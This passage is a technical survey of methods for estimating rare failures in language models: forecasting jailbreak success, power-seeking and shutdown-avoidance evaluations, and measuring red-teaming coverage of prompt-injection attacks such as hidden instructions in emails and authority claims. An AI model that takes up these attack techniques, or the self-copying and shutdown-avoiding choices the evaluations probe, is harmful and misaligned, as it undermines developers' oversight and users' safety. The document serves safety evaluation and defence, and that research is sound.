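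Estimates for real user traffic can also be wrong because prompt features may be correlated in ways that can't be learned from the model's weights. Suppose a model fails on prompts that are in verse, mention a chemical and ask for a reply in Portuguese, and that each feature occurs in one prompt in 1,000. If the features were independent, the trigger probability would be 10⁻⁹. But if people start sharing a jailbreak template that combines all three, the true probability could be thousands of times higher.

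### Following a distribution through the network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, including Hilton, estimate the average output of a particular network over all its inputs. They do this by following the whole computation, without running any inputs through the network. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

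The method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The method starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and updates them one layer at a time. If the activations have means μ and covariances Σ, multiplying by the weight matrix W gives means of exactly Wμ and covariances of exactly WΣWᵀ.

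The function that follows requires an approximation. The version that tracks two orders treats each number as normally distributed and uses a formula to calculate the new mean and variance. If a number has mean 0 and variance 1, replacing its negative values with zero gives a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A small covariance between two such numbers shrinks to about a quarter. Versions that track more orders correct for departures from normality but require more computation.

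This works because the networks are wide and random. Each layer computes sums of many activations with unrelated weights, and such sums are close to normally distributed. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough required error, their faster version is asymptotically faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, and their main experiments use a non-polynomial one.

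Those experiments used networks of width 256. For the same amount of computation, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the version that tracked four orders did worse than sampling. The approximation errors build up from layer to layer, while sampling's error doesn't grow with depth.

For rare events, Wu and colleagues measured how often an output would exceed 3 in networks with four hidden layers. They tracked three orders and compared the method with four baselines:

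- Naive sampling used 5,695 inputs, which takes about the same amount of computation.
- Gaussian extrapolation used samples to estimate the mean and variance just before the threshold, then assumed a normal distribution.
- Cumulant extrapolation also used samples to estimate the third-order cumulant.
- The last baseline always guessed zero.

With 5,695 inputs, naive sampling becomes unreliable below a probability of about 1 in 5,700. At a probability 100 times lower, about 2×10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 percent. Naive sampling would have an error of about 1,000 percent, because most runs would contain no events and the occasional run with one would overestimate the probability 100-fold. Always guessing zero would be more accurate, with an error of 100 percent.

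Cumulant propagation outperformed all four baselines for probabilities down to about 2×10⁻⁸. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero. Cumulant extrapolation came second, which suggests that the third-order cumulant is useful and that propagating it through the network estimates it better than sampling does.

### From random to trained networks

All of these networks were untrained. Training adjusts the weights together, so a neuron's inputs may no longer add up like unrelated random numbers. A planted trigger is an extreme case because it may depend on a few precisely chosen weights and affect almost none of the averages that the method tracks. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, and treating only the second as random. They expect that finding the structured part will require access to the network's training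 history, and they leave this to future work.

Language models add other difficulties. They have dozens of layers and, unlike these MLPs, use attention to combine information from different tokens. No one can write down a formula for the distribution of user prompts.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is betting that methods of this kind can eventually catch up. Wu and colleagues make what they call a bold conjecture that a method that reasons about a network's internals can match or beat any other estimation procedure, provided it has access to the process that produced the weights. This would imply, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, related ideas have opened up many concrete technical problems over about 15 months.

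So far, this work has been limited to random networks. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition to improve on these estimates. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is to develop methods for trained networks, which it describes as "remarkably hard".

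### Training a model to lower the estimate

A good estimate could also serve as a training signal. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower it. Wu and Hilton point out that with importance sampling this amounts to adversarial training, the standard practice of searching for inputs that cause a failure and training the model on them. If the search finds no triggers, the estimate is zero and provides no training signal.

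A training run with 100 million random inputs has only about a 10 percent chance of including an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, so ordinary training would usually never correct it. Wu and colleagues argue that training on an estimate of the event's probability could make a model avoid it far more reliably, even if it never occurs during training. This would matter most if the input distribution later changed and the event became common.

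Latent adversarial training also avoids searching over inputs. It looks for changes to a model's activations that cause bad behavior and trains the model to behave well despite them. But it doesn't estimate how likely those activations are to occur, so a developer can't use it to measure how much the risk has fallen.

So far, Wu and colleagues have tested training with such estimates only on a simple task without rare events. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation to estimate the average difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with about the same computation per step. One likely reason is that sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, while the errors from cumulant propagation are similar each time. Another is that the method's guarantees apply to random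 networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it learns.

The QLD estimate is also less reliable as a training target than as a measurement, because training can lower it without removing the model's triggers. The model can instead change so that its triggering activations lie where the method's independence assumption makes them look nearly impossible. Gradient descent follows whichever change lowers the estimate fastest. To find out which change happened, a developer would need a second method that doesn't share the assumption. Search is the obvious candidate, but it can't confirm that training removed a trigger if it couldn't have found that trigger before training.

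## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small test

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Jones and colleagues measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer, and extrapolate from the highest ones, whereas splitting and importance sampling look for the failures themselves. Extrapolation can work even if every answer in the test was harmless, because the prompts still differ in their elicitation probabilities. If the highest probability is about one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts, it will probably be higher still among 100,000.

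### The Gumbel-tail method

The extrapolation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Its central theorem is that as the number of independent draws from one distribution grows, the distribution of their maximum, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families. The Weibull family applies only to values with a hard upper limit. The Fréchet family applies to heavy tails, where extreme values are relatively common. The Gumbel family covers many distributions in between, including the normal and the exponential.

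Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel case, but for a transformed probability. They give a prompt with elicitation probability p the score

s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then assume that among high-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share that score above s follows a straight line:

ln Pr[score > s] = a·s + b,

where a is negative. Let sₙ be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The share above it is 1/n, so

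−ln n = a·sₙ + b,

and therefore

sₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Undoing the transformation gives the forecast probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−sₙ)).

The last line of the derivation in Jones and colleagues' paper has ln n − b, but the line before it gives ln n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has the correct version. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because with it the forecast probability would be above 37 percent for even the rarest behaviors.

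To find a and b, Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test prompts, these run from roughly the 1-in-100 level to the 1-in-1,000 level. Suppose the fitted line gives p = 10⁻⁶ at the first level and p = 10⁻⁴ at the second. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. A straight line in s means that every further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by two thirds again:

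| Number of prompts | −ln p | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.8 | 45% |

In this example a is about −5.7 and b about −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 99.6 percent.

The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100 percent. If the straight line were fitted to ln p instead, each tenfold increase in prompts would multiply the probability by 100, and the forecast for a million prompts would be 10,000 percent.

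The theory only partly supports the straight line. A normal distribution, for example, belongs to the Gumbel family, but its line bends. The bend matters less further into the tail, though a test of 1,000 prompts may not reach far enough. Jones and colleagues also argue by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, where a model's error falls predictably as computation grows. Neither argument shows that a given model's ten highest scores lie on a line that continues to the 1-in-100,000 level, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

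### Forecasts for dangerous substances

The main experiments used the model-written requests described earlier, which covered ten chemical and nine biological substances. Jones and colleagues removed requests that already contained the key piece of the answer. They computed elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, then divided the requests into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

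The log-normal baseline, included for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all the test scores and uses it to predict the extremes. Its fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
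|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72 percent of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of these misses matter little in practice, because the true values went down to about 10⁻⁴⁰, and confusing 10⁻³⁰ with 10⁻³⁵ would not change any decision.

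Larger tests helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline. As the test grew from 100 to 1,000 requests, the method's average error for worst-query risk fell from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's fell only from 2.4 to 2.3. Jones and colleagues report that 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten with 900 test requests and 90,000 in deployment.

The baseline did worst on behavior frequency, the share of prompts that score above a threshold. Jones and colleagues forecast this share only when too few test prompts exceeded the threshold to count directly. The tail is steep there, so a moderate error in the predicted scores becomes a very large error in the predicted share. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts over many test sets halved their error to 0.4 orders of magnitude, which suggests that much of the error came from which prompts happened to be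 in each test set. A developer with only one test set can't reduce the error this way.

The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Jones and colleagues treat 50 percent as unbiased, but even a perfect forecast of the 1-in-n level would be too low about 63 percent of the time for large n, because the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds that level is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The method therefore overestimates more than the comparison with 50 percent suggests. Overestimating risk is the better error for a safety test, as long as the method also errs in that direction for other behaviors.

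Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the overestimate to the fitting procedure. Judging from their plots, Jones and colleagues treat the highest of m test scores as the 1-in-(m + 1) level. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line overstates how quickly scores rise with the number of prompts. With ten fitted points, the forecast is too high on average even when the true tail is perfectly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias, but the forecasts still vary from one test set to the next.

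### From a fixed sentence to any harmful answer

Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, so even an accurate forecast can greatly underestimate the chance of a harmful answer.

A smaller experiment addressed this by sampling 100 or 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether the keyword appeared anywhere in them. Jones and colleagues used 10,000 requests and kept only substances for which every request in a first batch of 100 had an elicitation probability below 0.5. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst request in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When the highest probability rose from below 0.5 in the test to above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5 three quarters of the time.

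The error of 0.17 is not comparable to the 1.7 for fixed sentences, even though it is ten times smaller. With 100 answers per request, the smallest nonzero probability that sampling can measure is 1 percent, so the true values had much less room to vary. The result shows that the method can work on sampled answers when failures are fairly common, but it provides little evidence about requests that fail once in a million tries.

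Better estimates of the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful answer could extend the test to rarer failures. Angell and colleagues propose using their importance-sampling estimates for this, and Parulekar and Liu suggest using results from their activation-based method. The importance-sampling estimates fit more directly because they are already estimates of that probability.

### Power-seeking and red-teaming budgets

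Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action when the people writing its instructions meant no harm. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts: 41 about gaining power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying itself or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the model's chance of choosing the misaligned option.

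The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors in those cases were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. The two methods did about equally well on scores that combined ten questions. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks.

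In another application, a red team has a fixed budget and must choose between two models to write its attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes better attacks, but the experiment assumed each one costs 10 to 100 times as much as an attack from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The red team tries 100 to 1,000 attacks from each model, forecasts the worst-query risk it would reach by spending the full budget on each, and picks the model with the higher forecast.

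Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecasts picked the better model 63 percent of the time. A baseline that always picked the model that was better in most combinations would have been right 54 percent of the time. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time, though Jones and colleagues do not give the baseline's accuracy for those cases. The gain is modest, but the forecasts add little cost if the red team plans to run the trial attacks anyway.

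### The chance of meeting a bad query

A developer may care less about the exact worst prompt than about whether any prompt will exceed some danger level τ. Angell and colleagues forecast this directly. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If queries arrive independently, the chance that all n stay at or below τ is F(τ)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting at least one above it is

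1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

This formula gives the 63 percent in the earlier example, where 0.1 percent of prompts were risky and the model received 1,000 queries.

Angell and colleagues tested this on the 7,725 Grok-3 rewordings described earlier and randomly assigned 30 percent of them to a test set. The F(τ) values from this set closely predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70 percent.

This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set. Because the split was random, almost every request had rewordings on both sides, so the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the test. Keeping all rewordings of a request on the same side would have shown whether the forecast carries over to new requests.

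Angell and colleagues take F(τ) directly from the test results, without assuming a Gumbel tail. This avoids errors from a wrong tail shape, but the method can't forecast beyond the worst test query. If no test query exceeds τ, the formula gives zero however large n is. If one of about 2,300 does, the forecast for 1,000 new queries is 35 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of queries above τ allows forecasts from 1 to 91 percent. The Gumbel-tail line could supply F(τ) above the highest test score, but this requires the Gumbel assumption.

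### Ten points and the shape of the tail

Even if the straight line is exactly right, a slope estimated from ten points will typically be off by about a third. In the worked example, if the 1-in-1,000 level is known and only the rate at which scores rise beyond it is wrong by a third, the forecast ranges from 0.5 to 4.4 percent for 100,000 prompts and from 16 to 70 percent for a billion. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires six.

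Using more points reduces the noise but also brings in lower scores that may not follow the tail's line. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off in forecasts of extreme losses. One of Schwarzer and Niekum's tests measured how improbable existing chatbot replies were under a model. In that test, raising the number of fitted points from 10 to 500 made the average error about six times larger.

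Ten points also can't show whether the tail belongs to the Gumbel family.

 

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) calculates that detecting a modest difference in tail shape between two models takes about 1,570 points from each tail, or roughly 31,400 prompts per model. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the tail's shape substantially. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank about thirtyfold, to nearly zero.

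Zhou's larger runs also give some support for the Gumbel assumption. The toxicity scores of four models' answers seemed to have heavy tails when Zhou analyzed them as raw probabilities. After a logarithmic transformation that removed the limits at 0 and 1, the tails were close to the Gumbel shape, though two of the four were slightly lighter. This doesn't directly test Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which use elicitation probabilities rather than scores for single answers.

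### A second kind of failure

Fitting more points would not help if the test contains no example of the most dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose that in the worked example, one prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual style of attack that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 5 percent chance of including one. The other 95 percent of tests would produce the same forecast, that the worst of 100,000 prompts succeeds 1.7 percent of the time. But 100,000 prompts would contain about five of the unusual attacks, so the worst prompt's true success rate would almost certainly be at least 50 percent.

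Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case. They told Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, to keep a password secret, and measured how likely each prompt was to make it reveal the password. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of more than 50.

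The method also failed on prompts that were not designed to defeat it. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat collection and measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the highest actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no consistent trend as models grew.

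These are the most direct later tests of the method, and they weaken the case for treating its overestimates as a safety margin. But their conditions were harder than those of the original experiments. The test sets had 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest set Jones and colleagues used, and the reported factors come from the least favorable deployment sizes. The direction of the error varied even in larger tests. For a closely related score on Qwen3-0.6B, with ten times as many prompts in deployment as in the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000.

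Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the experiments on dangerous substances, because doing so would require releasing potentially hazardous material. The original results therefore still lack a direct replication.

Forecasts of repeated attacks have had similar problems. These forecasts predict how many requests on a fixed list of harmful requests will succeed as an attacker makes more attempts at each. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried fitting a single smooth distribution to all the requests' success probabilities. The fit was poor because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the success rate does not follow one fixed power law, and that having only 400 prompts limited most of its fits.

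### Changing traffic and adaptive attackers

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and even a very small difference between the two can make the forecast wrong. A new jailbreak that makes up one prompt in 100,000 barely affects any average, but it may be the worst prompt on most days. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two distributions are almost identical by standard measures, the gap between their worst prompts can be arbitrarily large if the deployment is large enough.

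In the password experiment, the typical forecasting error grew from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude when the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and deployment contained the other kinds. With this larger shift, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

Attackers who adapt their prompts deliberately cause this kind of shift. The forecast of 1.7 percent applies to the worst of 100,000 independently drawn prompts. An attacker who notices that one prompt comes close to working can write variations on it, and may find a far worse prompt within a few hundred attempts. Treating those attempts as independent draws would greatly understate the risk.

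Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in recent traffic. This would reduce the mismatch between test and deployment and let a developer update the forecast as new kinds of prompts appear. It would still miss an attack that first appears after the latest update.

### Changing the model or sampling the tail

If common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no forecasting method that sees only common prompts can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast failures in the deployment set from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. A restriction discourages adjustments that reduce the error by making the model more dangerous to match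 a high forecast.

In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords and made leaks far less likely. On toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version reduced the error about threefold. An earlier attempt on those prompts had seemed to work, but the trained models answered ordinary questions mostly with strings of asterisks. Training also needs large sets of prompts that include the rare kinds, so it doesn't solve the problem of unanticipated failures.

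Another option is to sample the tail instead of extrapolating to it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to whole prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using only the model's answers. Their program turns a short list of random numbers into a prompt, and small changes to those numbers can lead gradually to prompts with more extreme answers. They tested ten open-weight models for extremely long answers and endless repetition, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long answers only. Some estimates took as few as 200 model calls.

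Splitting requires a score that increases gradually. Length and repetition do, but harmful instructions would need a different score. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior would occur in deployment.

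## Measuring how much of the failure space red teaming has covered

A forecast based on test prompts can fail badly if the most dangerous kind of prompt never appears in the test. Red teaming can also miss kinds of failure, because 400 successful attacks may all exploit the same weakness. Researchers therefore try to measure coverage, the share of a defined space of inputs or failure types that a search has reached. They can also estimate the missing mass, the total probability of the failure types that have not yet appeared.

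### Red teaming as a search

An automated red team is a program that searches for inputs in the triggering set. Typically, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses the score to write its next prompt. Some developers also train the attacker with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

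If the score measures only success, the best policy is to repeat one strategy. Suppose an attacker has ten strategies, one of which works 60 percent of the time and the other nine 50 percent of the time. If it uses strategy k for a share qₖ of its attempts and that strategy succeeds at rate rₖ, its overall success rate is

Σ qₖrₖ.

Suppose an attacker has ten strategies, one that works 60 percent of the time and nine that each work 50 percent of the time. Using all ten equally gives a success rate of 51 percent, and using only the best gives 60 percent. An attacker trained to maximize its success rate will therefore drop the other nine, and the developer may never learn about them.

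He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *ASPIRE*, using AI agents that read emails, calendars and other outside content. Their attacks, called indirect prompt injections, hide instructions in that content for the agent to follow. They describe each attack by its consequence, its method and where the text is hidden, and count each combination that works at least once as one vulnerability. One part of their system explores untested combinations, and another exploits promising ones by repairing and varying them.

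| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Judged by success rate, exploiting alone beats exploring alone, but it finds less than a third as many vulnerabilities.

### Collapse onto one strategy

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its production models. The training used self-play, in which attacker and defender models learn at the same time. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

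In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Keeping the defender fixed during training also made collapse more likely, and the resulting attackers did worse against other models. The remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. No single attack works well against all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its particular weakness.

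To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer. This shows that the attacker used different attacks for different defenders, but it could still have used just one strategy against each. They also report a wide variety of attacks within a single training environment, but they base this on reading examples and give no coverage figure.

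Before GPT-Red, OpenAI had already observed in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. Rewarding novelty alone would encourage attacks that are new but ineffective.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared several attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks such as banking and travel booking. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. At equal cost, the attacker Climbing the Hill, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84.1 percent of the scenarios. More than 99 percent of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. Another attacker, PIMiner, used each of its three most common techniques in at least 72 percent of its successes.

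A concentrated search can also miss failures within the attacker's reach. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only one technique, which imitates the turns of a conversation, the model resisted in 36 percent. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so its search missed many working attacks.

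Developers train new models on the attacks that red teams find, so a narrow search can also weaken those models' defenses. In another experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added attacks clustered around two templates to a model's safety training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

### What different coverage measures count

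The simplest measure is the share of harm categories in which a search has found at least one failure. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write it as

C = (1/k) · #{j : max Vⱼ > τⱼ}.

Here k is the number of categories, Vⱼ is a prompt's failure score in category j, and τⱼ is the score needed to count as a failure. The maximum is taken over all the prompts found. Fifty versions of one jailbreak add no more to this measure than a single version, so it is harder to inflate than a raw count of failures. But it reaches its highest value as soon as each category has one failure. Wei and colleagues found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, covering all six of their categories, but six vulnerabilities, one per category, would have given the same value.

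Counting attack techniques gives a finer measure. Damianakis and Psounis use their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their attacker, AutoPI, writes an injection for every sub-technique and reworks the ones that fail. At equal cost, this version of AutoPI broke 42.9 percent of the AgentDojo scenarios, about half as many as Climbing the Hill. But its successes covered 31 techniques, compared with 21 for Climbing the Hill and 22 for PIMiner, even though those two had more attempts in the coverage comparison than in the equal-cost one.

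Technique counts depend on the number of successes, because a longer list of successful attacks is more likely to include a rare technique. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. Equalizing the number of successes cut AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5. AutoPI also has an advantage because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure coverage.

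Measuring variety by the distance between prompts requires no taxonomy. A program converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and averages the distances between pairs. By this measure, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's with one embedding model and more varied with another. But on the scenarios that AutoPI's standard starting attack could not break, AutoPI's attacks were more varied with both models. AutoPI's advantage in variety therefore depends partly on the measure and the scenarios.

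Distance is also easy to inflate. Damianakis and Psounis report that attackers trained to produce distant prompts learned to change capital letters and add irrelevant opening words. These changes alter the text but not the attack. When the reward is the average distance from all previous prompts, each new prompt affects that average less as the history grows, and *DiveR-CT* (2025) reports that novelty stagnates.

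All of these measures can hide how unevenly the failures are spread. Suppose a search finds 100 failures of four types. Whether there are 25 of each or 97 of one type and one of each of the others, it has reached all four. He and colleagues therefore add two measures from ecology. If pₖ is the share of failures in category k and there are K categories, the normalized Shannon entropy is

−Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K,

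and the Gini–Simpson index is

1 − Σ pₖ².

The index is the chance that two randomly chosen failures belong to different categories. The even split gives an entropy of 1 and an index of 0.75, while the uneven one gives 0.12 and 0.06.

In tests by He and colleagues, two attacker models had nearly the same entropy across methods (0.775 and 0.768), but across consequences the stronger model scored 0.903 and the weaker one 0.593. The weaker model varied its wording and disguises but mostly caused the same few kinds of damage. A developer who measured only the variety of methods would have considered the two searches equally broad.

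Which defense looks better can also depend on whether one counts successful tests or distinct ways to succeed. In tests by He et al., the defense MELON lowered their attacker's success rate only from 52.4 to 51.0 percent, while PI-Guard lowered it to 42.0 percent. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8 percent of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5 percent for PI-Guard.

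### Filling a grid with MAP-Elites

A grid combines several categories, such as the type of harm and the style of attack, and a search can aim to fill every cell. The standard algorithm for this is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015 for problems such as robot design. Applied to prompts, it works as follows:

1. Choose the axes, divide them into cells, and place a few starting prompts in the grid.
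2. Pick a stored prompt and change it to make a new one.
3. Run the new prompt on the target model, score the answer, and determine which cell the prompt belongs to.
4. Store the new prompt if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The prompt stored in each cell is called that cell's elite. Prompts compete only within their own cell, so a prompt that scores 0.4 stays in an otherwise empty cell even if a prompt elsewhere scores 0.95. MAP-Elites keeps the weaker prompt, which an ordinary search would discard, partly because small changes to it may lead to strong prompts in neighboring cells.

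Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applied this algorithm to language models. Its axes were risk category, such as fraud or violence, and attack style, such as role play. A language model rewrote a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell, rather than changing it at random. A judge model then compared the target's answers to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and kept the prompt that produced the more harmful answer. In 2026, researchers used similar grids to map failures in three models.

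With ten risk categories and ten attack styles, the grid has 100 cells. Any candidate may enter an empty cell, so a cell can hold a prompt that rarely or never works. To measure how many kinds of failure the search has found, a researcher should count only the cells whose prompt has an elicitation probability above a stated threshold. If 60 cells pass, coverage is 60 percent.

The other 40 cells are harder to interpret because the model may resist those attacks, or the search may not have been thorough enough. AutoPI's successes against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, covered only nine of the 34 techniques, which doesn't show how many of the other 25 could work. He and colleagues therefore record failed and untested combinations separately, and don't treat a failed attempt as proof of safety.

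### Coverage depends on the chosen axes

Every coverage figure depends on the axes someone chose. Suppose the researcher with 60 successful cells adds a third axis for ten languages. The grid grows from 100 cells to 1,000. If each of the 60 prompts is in one language, coverage falls from 60 percent to 6 percent, even though the model, the prompts and the triggering set haven't changed.

Some axes have a natural list of values. An AI agent's software specifies which tools it can use and which sources it can read, so it is meaningful that He and colleagues reached 98.4 percent of the tools and all of the environments. Attack techniques and the wording of requests have no such list. For wording, two people could reasonably divide the same prompts into 20 styles or 200.

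Red teaming may cover 100 percent of a list of attack techniques only because the list is short. AutoPI and the three other adaptive attackers in the comparison together succeeded with all 34 techniques in the PIAtlas taxonomy. Six of these worked only for AutoPI, and AutoPI failed with three. But AutoPI also had no success with 54 of the 132 sub-techniques, and neither total includes techniques missing from the taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis say the list will grow as people discover new techniques, and that a different taxonomy would give different results.

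A finer grid doesn't solve this problem, because a failure that differs from known ones in an unexpected way still has no cell of its own. To estimate how much is missing from the list of known failures, a researcher needs to know how often new types appear.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a red team has found n failures, drawn independently from the same distribution, and has assigned each to one type. Let pᵢ be the probability that a failure is of type i. The missing mass U is the sum of pᵢ over the types not yet found, which equals the probability that the next failure will be of a new type.

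The researcher knows neither these probabilities nor how many types exist. But there is a simple way to estimate U, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If s is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, the estimate is

U ≈ s/n.

We can see why by setting aside one of the n failures at random and treating the other n − 1 as the sample. That failure is of a new type exactly when none of the others share its type. This is true of s of the n failures, so the chance of picking one is s/n.

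The algebra gives the same result. Type i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

E[s/n] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1),

where E is the average over all possible samples. Since (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) is the chance that type i is absent from n − 1 failures, the right-hand side is the average missing mass after n − 1 failures. One more failure can only reduce the missing mass, so s/n is slightly too high on average after n failures.

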